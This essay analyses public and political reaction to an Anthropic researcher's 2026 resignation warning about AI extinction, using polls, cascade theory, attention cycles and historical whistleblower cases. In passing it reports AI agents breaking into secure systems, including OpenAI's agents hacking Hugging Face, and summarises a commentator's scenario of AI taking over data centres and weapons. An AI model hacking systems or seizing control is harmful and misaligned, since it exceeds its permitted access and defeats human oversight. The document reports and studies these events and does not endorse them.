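- Three people who work for AI policy nonprofits were the first to quote the post, all within 15 minutes, although the account had almost no followers. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project.
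- In 2022 Coxon had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The fourteenth person to quote the post worked for another of Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations.
- Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill on superintelligence ready to release that week.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, described a similar sequence of events on a podcast. The newsletter Amuse on X added that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, had recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

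Most of this shows that Coxon planned his announcement and that people in AI safety know one another. Newspapers routinely agree to hold an exclusive until a set time, as paddo notes. The funding shows a network with shared beliefs, which its members don't hide. For the theory to hold, Anthropic's investors would also have to gain from an employee telling the world, weeks before a flotation, that the company is gambling with people's lives. The theory's supporters answer that strict rules would favour the biggest companies, but Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt Anthropic as much as any other company.

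Coxon's answer to one question on Fox looks bad. Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he said "Not at all". Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises a later investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Neither he nor the firm responded immediately. He later told Hindustan Times that he decided on his own to leave, then took advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified him. Even that account is hard to reconcile with his answer to Baier, unless he thought the question was only about the decision to quit.

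Lambert calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which he considers normal practice, and that politicians then took up an issue that was already getting attention. The group chats are his guess. He notes that Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day, which made everything look more coordinated than it may have been. Lambert also considers extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, so he had no obvious wish to defend Coxon. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, is harsher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) portrays Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who timed his resignation with help from an organised movement, but he grants that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

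Coordination explains how an almost unknown account got noticed in the first 15 minutes. It is a much less convincing explanation for the next 170 million views, because the same network had organised publicity before. Encode AI, Calvin's employer, also supported the July letter, which had a planned launch and far better-known names. Zoë Hitzig timed a New York Times essay to her resignation from OpenAI in February. If an organised campaign could reach Coxon's numbers whenever it wanted, its organisers would presumably have done so earlier.

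### Luck, and two kinds of cascade

None of the people involved seems to have expected the response. Coxon said he was "very surprised by everything", and Lambert thinks the decisive fact is that nobody knew the thread would spread so widely. Elon Musk, who owns X, couldn't recall a post from a nearly new account getting such a response.

Two theories explain how a small early advantage can grow this large. In Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, someone expresses a fear and others repeat it. Each repetition makes the fear easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads to more repetition. This can happen without any of these people reasoning about the evidence.

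In an information cascade, each person reasons soundly from their own hunch and what others have done. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be serious or empty, and each reader has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. The first two readers think it is serious and share it. The third reader's hunch is that it's empty, but she can see that two people judged otherwise. Two hunches against one make the warning twice as likely to be serious as empty, so she shares it too, and so does everyone after her for the same reason. If the warning is in fact empty, there is a one in nine chance that the first two readers are both wrong, and then everyone after them is wrong too. Shares after the second add no evidence, because those readers would have shared the warning whatever their own hunch was.

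Both theories predict that nearly identical warnings can get very different amounts of attention, depending on who happens to see them first or how an algorithm ranks them in the first hour. That fits the record from 2023 to 2026 fairly well. But chance is hard to test with one success, because it would also have been consistent with Leike's thread spreading widely and Coxon's getting little attention.

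Hubinger, Marks and Benton clearly weren't part of a cascade, because they were reporting views they already held before Coxon posted. Most of the people who spread the thread had no comparable knowledge to add. Lichtenberg, who thinks the hostile mood made a cascade easier to start, warns that cascades can make agreement look much wider than it is. The 164,000 reposts may therefore reflect only a few independent judgements about whether AI is dangerous, and the best-informed of those came from a handful of people at Anthropic on the first night.

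## Did the warnings change what the public believes?

The warnings seem to have changed American beliefs about AI much less than the headlines of September 2026 implied. In May 2023 about six in ten Americans already thought AI could threaten civilisation, and in October 2026 about six in ten voters thought something very similar. General dislike of AI grew in between, but much of the increase came before Jacob Coxon resigned. The warnings may have done more to make people think about a danger they already believed in, an effect polls rarely measure.

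### Believing it and caring about it

Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still hardly ever think about it. Pollsters measure belief by asking whether a thing is true or likely, and salience by asking which issues matter most. A poll can therefore find that many people think AI might kill everyone but few rank it among the most important issues.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and did not put AI among their top two issues.

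About 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two priorities. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, 5% or 6% ranked AI that highly. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a priority.

Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without meaning much by it. Others may see nothing they can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The poll behind the article, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that few Americans think either main party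 is better at handling AI, so worried voters have no obvious way to vote on the issue.

A warning could therefore have a large political effect without changing anyone's beliefs, if it made people who already expected disaster start to care about it. Asking The Argument's question again after September would test this. The nearest substitute is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development. However, the question was about the companies rather than Coxon, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

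AI was a significant issue in the midterm campaign by early October, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, but this doesn't mean that extinction was. In the same poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of illegal immigration, foreign competition or large corporations. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, when he told Reuters what should worry Americans more than competition with China, listed jobs first and human health and safety second.

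### How much of the concern came first

Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported the earliest widely quoted Reuters/Ipsos result, in the month that Geoffrey Hinton left Google. It also found that more than two-thirds of Americans were worried about AI's negative effects in general. Hinton's interview may have raised these figures a little, but the OpenAI resignations were a year away, and ChatGPT had been out for about six months.

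In August 2025, 58% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they feared AI could put the future of humankind at risk, and 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have consequences that people ultimately couldn't control. That is close to the main claim of most insider warnings, and a majority of the public already believed it a year before Coxon's warning.

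The Bullfinch Group ran another poll on almost the same days one year earlier, from 6 to 11 September 2025. The campaign group Demand Progress published the results in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which reports that 63% thought AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years. The question gave nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples, which probably encouraged people to say yes. It was also about misuse by people, which is a different fear from Coxon's.

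Dislike of AI in general did grow. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, 55% of a sample of 1,397 adults thought so, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters that finished on 3 March, covered by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig had resigned in public weeks before both polls. Neither had an audience large enough to move national opinion by 11 points, and jobs, data centres and chatbots in schools are all more likely causes.

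Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy organisation, thinks people fear AI mainly because they have heard frightening stories about it and not yet felt its benefits. The Romanian news channel Digi24 quotes him predicting that experience will catch up. The evidence is mixed. HotHardware notes that the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to more than half in the same year that opinion of AI soured. A Chapman University survey found that 46% of weekly users feared AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, so this gap doesn't show that using it reassures anyone.

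The Chapman survey does not show a reaction to Coxon, because the researchers interviewed their 1,221 respondents earlier, between 7 and 21 April. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, announced that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. But the researchers had never before asked specifically about AI, so it could hardly have entered the list earlier.

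### Why polls from the same months disagree

Journalists often treated the polls published after Coxon resigned as a response to the warnings. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

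Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, linked this to Coxon's resignation and the essay Dario Amodei published afterwards. But the "now" in the title implies a change, which a single poll can't show. "Terrified" is also a strong word for a group whose most common answer was that the risk is moderate.

Other pollsters asked about the same danger in different words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones.

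| When | Pollster and sample | What respondents thought | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, Americans | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% | Reuters |
| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos, Americans | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% | Government Technology |
| 6–11 September 2025 | Bullfinch Group, 2,000 adults | AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years | 63% | Demand Progress |
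| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% | Blaze Media |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
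| Six days to 5 October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% | Reuters |
| October 2026 | Ipsos, adults | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

The 2026 poll results range from 27% to 73%, and most of that spread probably comes from the wording of the questions. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, Reuters/Ipsos that it could happen, and Politico that the risk is moderate, but they would have to tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of more than 10% alarmed many people, would be among the 73% in that poll who didn't call extinction likely, unless his real figure is far above 10%.

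This makes it easy to mistake a difference between polls for a change in opinion. Someone comparing The Argument's 27% from June with Quinnipiac's 73% from September could conclude that fear of extinction had nearly tripled over the summer.

Support for stopping AI development depends on wording too. Given a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% of Politico's American respondents chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Public First asked the same question in five other countries, and Digi24 reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 47% chose it, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, found that most were worried AI would harm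 people on its own initiative, yet few wanted development to stop. Most Americans seem to prefer something milder than Coxon's temporary ban when a pollster offers it.

### Questions asked in the same words

To test fairly whether the warnings changed public opinion, pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question before and after the warnings. Few published polls do this.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers the longest period. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, but by September 2026 liberals were much more worried than conservatives. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll repeated several questions from August 2025. Answers changed clearly on whether the US government should let AI choose military targets, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？*, a Taiwanese article on the poll.

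| Question | Who | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | Conservatives | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 | YouGov |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Voters | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | Reuters |
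| Government should not use AI to choose military targets | Voters | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | 聯合新聞網 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Adults | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, late September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Adults | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, mid-September 2026 | Reuters |

The third row is the most useful, because the question is almost exactly what Coxon warned about. Between the two polls came the hacking by AI agents, the staff letter of July 2026, Coxon's 170 million views and weeks of television coverage. About the same share of voters held the view afterwards. (The 58% from August 2025 in the earlier table seems to cover all adults rather than registered voters, so comparing it with 62% would suggest a rise that Reuters itself did not find.)

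Beliefs could still have changed while the total stayed steady. People who had thought AI might be dangerous may have become much surer of it, which a yes-or-no question can't detect. Some people may have become convinced that AI is dangerous while others, perhaps after hearing Donald Trump call the warnings a hoax, stopped believing it.

YouGov's figures fit that last possibility. The liberal share rose by 19 points and the conservative share didn't change. If insiders had persuaded people by what they said, conservatives should have moved at least a little, especially since Coxon gave one of his first interviews to Fox News. It seems more likely that people took their lead from politicians. Over those years Trump became the most vocal supporter of American AI, and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. But I can't rule out that the warnings persuaded liberals while Trump cancelled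 out their effect among his supporters. The figures come from two dates three years apart, so they don't show when liberals changed their minds.

Other polls from the autumn show a similar gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, however, equal shares of Trump and Harris voters (17%) thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

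YouGov's headline about concerns "rising quickly" leaves some doubt that the September warnings had no effect. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which it presented as a response to that week's warnings. General worry may well have risen while belief in catastrophe did not change.

Answers to the military question moved by eight points, and Google DeepMind staff had warned about this subject. But Alex Turner's essays had a small audience compared with Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon or the war with Iran, and those two events probably did more to change voters' minds.

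### Twelve days in September

The shortest interval in the table is the one around Coxon's resignation. In August, 36% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society. In the poll of 17 to 20 September, the share was 39%, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. Reuters mentioned the resignation in its report, but these two figures alone don't show whether it caused the rise.

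The three-point rise between the August and September polls may not reflect a real change in opinion. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points either way. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference between them is larger, about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), because both polls contain errors. The true change could therefore have been anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. Each poll would need about 4,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point rise. The result on a similar Quinnipiac question fell by two points between March and September, which is also within the normal range of error.

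Suppose the rise was real, though. Between Coxon's post and the end of the poll, Americans also heard about the following:

- In the week of 8 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its models.
- On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.
- Trump dismissed the warnings, and Sanders's bill brought the idea of a ban into the news.
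- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed the calls for a pause.
- On 18 September, the second day of the poll, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order speeding up new standards for overseeing AI.

The backlash against data centres also continued. The question was about AI's impact on society today, so someone angry about a data centre would have a good reason to answer "negative" without having heard of Coxon.

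Some of these events were partly results of his resignation. Blaze Media says the warnings prompted Amodei to write his essay. If so, any effect the essay had on public opinion was also an effect of the warnings. The break-ins would have happened anyway, so their effect on opinion doesn't count as an effect of the warnings. A poll can't separate the effects of the essay and the break-ins when both dominate the same week's news.

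The ABC News results suggest that the recent break-ins influenced public opinion a good deal. In that poll, 73% of respondents rated AI hacking into secure computer systems a high risk, more than for any other danger, compared with 65% for job losses and 33% for extinction. After a month of warnings about AI acting by itself, Quinnipiac found that 52% were still more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

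Better surveys could narrow this down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a panel of American adults the same core questions twice in 2026, from February to March and from June to July. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes samples of 1,330 and 1,320. Both waves came before September, so they give a sense of which way opinion was already heading, and a third would show whether it changed direction. The weekly Economist/YouGov poll could give a tighter comparison if it asked the same question about AI every week. Neither would separate Coxon's effect on opinion from that of other news.

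### What experiments can add

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news, because researchers decide at random who sees the warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 participants in all and published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits.

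The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. This counts against a common criticism of insiders such as Coxon, that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems like bias and misinformation.

It also shows that a warning can change people's answers. But participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them and usually answer the questions within minutes. Someone who sees Coxon's thread on X may scroll past it, and may hear the next day that it's a hoax. If the effect fades in a few days, it could show up in an experiment but not in a national poll three weeks later, which would reconcile Hoes and Gilardi's result with the flat Reuters/Ipsos figures.

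Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines but not who gave the warning. Nobody seems to have tested whether it matters that the speaker is an insider. A simple experiment could show one group a warning from a researcher who has just resigned from an AI company, and show other groups the same words from a university professor, the same words from a chief executive, or nothing at all. Researchers could survey everyone right away and again a month later. They could also tell some participants that the researcher had given up shares, to test whether that sacrifice makes the warning more persuasive.

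Public First, polling for Politico, came closest to asking about insiders themselves. It asked whether staff at AI labs really believe that AI could kill everyone or are trying to promote their products. People in all six countries leaned towards thinking the staff were sincere, according to Digi24. In the United States, 26% chose the marketing explanation, and Trump voters were more likely to choose it than Harris voters.

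Landymore went too far in concluding from this that the public was largely "buying" what AI leaders were saying, because someone can think that Coxon is sincere and also that he's wrong. The question was also about AI staff, and Americans seem to think much less of the people who run the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An employee may therefore be more believable than a chief executive who says the same thing, but the two polls used different questions, and only an experiment could settle it.

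## How long did attention last?

The available figures are patchy, but they suggest that attention to Jacob Coxon's resignation peaked within days and had mostly faded by November. Attention to AI stayed high but moved to data centres, hacking and the midterm elections. The earlier warnings faded sooner, though some briefly drew attention again when someone else resigned. A few of the people who left have stayed in the news longer than their warnings did, because reporters now call them for comment. Two older cases, from nuclear power and social media, suggest that laws can pass long after news coverage peaks, and that they pass soonest when legislators were already working on them.

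### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and nobody has solved it. He was an economist writing about pollution. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints his five stages at length:

1. The problem exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
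2. A dramatic event, or a series of them, alarms the public. People are also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement, often millions of people.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
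5. The issue lingers with little attention and occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that people created at the peak mostly survive.

Downs thought a problem that had been through a cycle of public attention would still get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered. So it is fairer to compare interest before a warning with the level it settles at afterwards. Measured against peak interest, almost any warning would look like a failure.

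Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority of people, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting or no longer are. The risk of human extinction from AI easily meets the second condition, since millions of people use AI products and the industry is enormous. It doesn't fit the first condition well, because extinction would kill everyone but the risk has so far hurt nobody. If attention to AI doesn't follow the cycle, the most likely reason is that the subject stays exciting. Downs noted that interest in the causes of the 1960s riots fell sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. AI agents kept breaking into other people's computers through the summer of 2026, so reporters had new material whether or not anybody resigned.

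Governments tend to act early in the cycle, if they act at all. Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's theory and found that governments mostly created and reorganised agencies during the peak of public concern or just after it, though not in every policy area.

### Three ways to tell that a warning has faded

Fading attention to a warning should show up as fewer searches, news stories and mentions by legislators, though all three are harder to measure than they seem.

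Google Trends, the usual source for search data, scores searches relative to the busiest moment on the chart, which is set at 100. It doesn't give the number of searches, so a small rise and a very large one can look identical on separate charts. Search terms also change their meaning. After Donald Trump issued an executive order on the "Age of Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, American searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point, according to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*. Many of those searches would have been for the president's slogan, which makes the phrase a poor measure of fear of superhuman machines.

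Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories or congressional mentions for any of the warnings discussed here. Either count would be an imperfect measure of attention. A search of a news database may count the same agency story fifty times because fifty newspapers printed it, and may include stories about Coxon's shares that aren't about AI risk. Mentions in Congress are easy to search for in the official record, but the House began a seven-week recess the week after Coxon resigned, as Understanding AI pointed out. Members would have said less on the floor that autumn however often voters raised the subject.

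### Four peaks compared

The table lists the available evidence. Most of it is indirect, and the measures differ from row to row, so it can't support a precise ranking.

| Peak | Size at the time | What came afterwards | Published search data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2024 | 6.1 million views for Leike's thread | A senator's letter in August and Senate testimony in September | None known |
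| February 2026 | About 1 million views for Sharma's letter | Little until Coxon's resignation revived it | None known |
| July 2026 | 1,134 signatures at launch | 190 more in five days, at a falling rate | Hungarian searches for "Hugging Face", not for the letter |
| September 2026 | Over 170 million views for Coxon's thread | Over 1 million views for his November post | The change from August to September only |

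The 2024 warnings held attention longer in Washington than in the news. Senator Chuck Grassley sent his letter about staff contracts more than two months after OpenAI dropped the exit agreements, and William Saunders testified four months after Jan Leike's thread.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026 briefly got further attention because of those earlier cases. The Decoder presented it as an echo of the departures from OpenAI. It then received almost no attention for most of the next seven months. In September, Understanding AI mentioned both Sharma and Saunders to show that Coxon wasn't the first.

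Interest in the July letter is easier to track because the organisers displayed a running total of signatures. New signatures fell from about 90 in the first day after launch to about 49 the next day and about 17 a day over the three days after that. These figures measure the enthusiasm of lab employees rather than the public, though, and the keenest would have signed first.

Interest in the break-in that came before the letter lasted longer. Portfolio's *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026) found that Google searches in Hungary for "Hugging Face", the company OpenAI's agents had hacked, climbed steeply in August and September. Searches for Altman and Dario Amodei picked up only in September, and there were very few of them compared with searches for AI models. Searches for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not clearly jump. Hungary is one small country, but its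 searches suggest that people kept looking up the hacked company well after the hack.

### How high September went

The first week after Coxon's resignation is the best documented. In an article carried by Hindustan Times, the Wall Street Journal reported that daily traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI had risen more than tenfold, a record for the page. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, sold more copies of it on the Wednesday than he usually sells in a week. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit funded mainly by grants, received several individual donations, including one of $40,000. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said that two parents had asked him at his daughter's hockey match what was going on.

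These are all signs of attention rather than belief, and they are stronger evidence than a view count because each took people some effort. All of them date from the peak. Wikipedia publishes daily traffic for every article, so anyone could follow that measure into the winter, but no published report seems to have done so.

The most dramatic figure is also the least reliable. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reported that searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August. Google Trends marks rises of that size "breakout" instead of giving a number, which often means that hardly anyone had searched for the phrase before. A rise from 100 searches in August to 5,100 in September would be enough. The newspaper took its analysis from Nibble, a learning app, whose own report linked the trend to people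 noticing how little practical knowledge they have. The article also reported a rise in searches for water-purification tablets, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

### From September to December

A week after the resignation, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81*, from the newsletter of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that public attention had surged and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to it. The next four editions had headlines about talks between the United States and China, the White House accord that six companies signed, fears of mass AI hacking, and the midterms (AI Safety Newsletter, 2026). These headlines show a change of subject, but they are only a rough guide to public attention because the newsletter covers AI safety whether or not the public is interested.

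Former insiders were still in the news in late October, when Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind over military contracts, told a conference in India that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) covered the speech and mentioned Coxon's earlier warning. RadarOnline, a celebrity gossip site, would probably not have covered a talk by an alignment researcher before September.

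Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, called the elections of 3 November the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. The Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that groups spending heavily on pro-AI candidates had struggled to get them elected. He attributed the backlash to data centres. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) showed that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built nearby.

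The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) noted that local measures on data centres were the closest AI itself came to being on the ballot. Cato, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, played down the results, pointing out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Even so, voters who wanted to act on a fear of AI could vote against a data centre, but had no comparable measure on the risk of extinction.

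This resembles the last stage Downs described, in which parts of a faded issue may attach themselves to "some other problem that subsequently dominates center stage". CBS found that people who thought AI did more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres in their community. A voter alarmed by Coxon could easily be among them. But the data-centre campaign was under way months before he resigned, so it's at least as likely that the campaign drew attention to his warning as the other way round.

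Coxon's own audience had shrunk by then. On 13 November he posted the slide from Anthropic's investor presentation and, according to Infobae, called it an important factor in his decision to leave. Judging by the views on that one post, his reach on X was back to what it had been before the summer, when he was a fairly obscure researcher. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, he was outside its headquarters with protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told Agence France-Presse, in an interview carried by The Standard, that slowing the companies was now "a political problem" and no longer a technical one.

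Investors do not seem to have been put off for long. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, ten weeks after one of its researchers publicly said the company was gambling with people's lives. Its shares fell on the first day, but the company was still valued at $1.3 trillion.

The latest evidence is from late November and early December. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly newsletter covers AI risk in great detail, mentions senators calling for action in *AI #196*. He leads *AI #197* with AI's threat to encryption, then turns to a new flagship model from OpenAI and a second essay on pacing by Amodei, which set out what legislation should contain. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also just testified to Congress. Lawmakers were therefore still talking about AI three months after Coxon resigned, but no figures show whether they were still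 talking about him.

### Kokotajlo as a regular commentator

Daniel Kokotajlo was little known outside the industry when he left OpenAI in April 2024. Unlike most people who quit with a warning, he then made warning about AI his career.

He founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that writes forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and, in one of two endings, the AI kills almost everyone. The scenario gave people something to argue about long after his resignation had stopped being news. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. A continuation, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until that year. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* called it "buzzy" and found its economics absurd, since it assumed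 output would double every year on average for several years. Even this hostile review treated the work as a forecast and gave little weight to its link to a man who had resigned from OpenAI.

Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan came out the day Coxon resigned, and the next day National Public Radio had him explain how AI could take over. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, introduced him as a former OpenAI researcher who was influential in AI safety. He said that once AI systems control enough data centres, factories and weapons, nobody can recover from losing control of them. In October, Reuters quoted him on the election campaign.

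A listener should weigh these appearances differently from his resignation. In 2024 he put his equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. By 2026 warning about AI was his job, and his organisation depended on donors who share his view. He may still be right, but giving another interview doesn't show that he is willing to risk his own money. He also hasn't worked at a frontier lab for more than two years, so his inside knowledge is going out of date. Reporters who call him because he is quotable and available may leave audiences thinking that a second insider has confirmed what the first one said.

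Other staff who left have also founded organizations. In January 2026, Miles Brundage started a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, though that company is competing to build the technology. Coxon told Agence France-Presse he meant to join a nonprofit, but he thought there wasn't enough time left for safety research.

### The General Electric engineers, 1976

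On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, all experienced managers, resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Minor wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet, and Coxon said something similar about AI 50 years later. Sixteen days after resigning, the three men testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

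Critics called the resignations staged, as critics did with Coxon. The three men had links to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual movement whose members were campaigning for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear plants. Voters rejected it in June by about two to one, but days earlier the state legislature had passed milder laws as an alternative. One barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983, and it has kept new reactors out of California ever since.

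This came four months after the engineers resigned, but legislators had been holding hearings on the ballot measure since the previous autumn. The resignations at most strengthened the case for a compromise that was already on the way.

Federal protection took longer. In November 1978, two years and nine months after the resignations, Congress made it illegal to punish nuclear workers for reporting safety problems. Congress was adding similar clauses to several environmental laws in those years, so it is hard to establish how much the engineers influenced this one.

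They stayed in public life in much the same way as Kokotajlo. They set up a consultancy, MHB Technical Associates, and advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. It opened in March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which did far more than any resignation to hold the public's attention. In March 2011, 35 years after Bridenbaugh left General Electric, reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. Reporters went back to him because he had worried in the 1970s about the type of containment those reactors used.

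### Frances Haugen and Facebook, 2021

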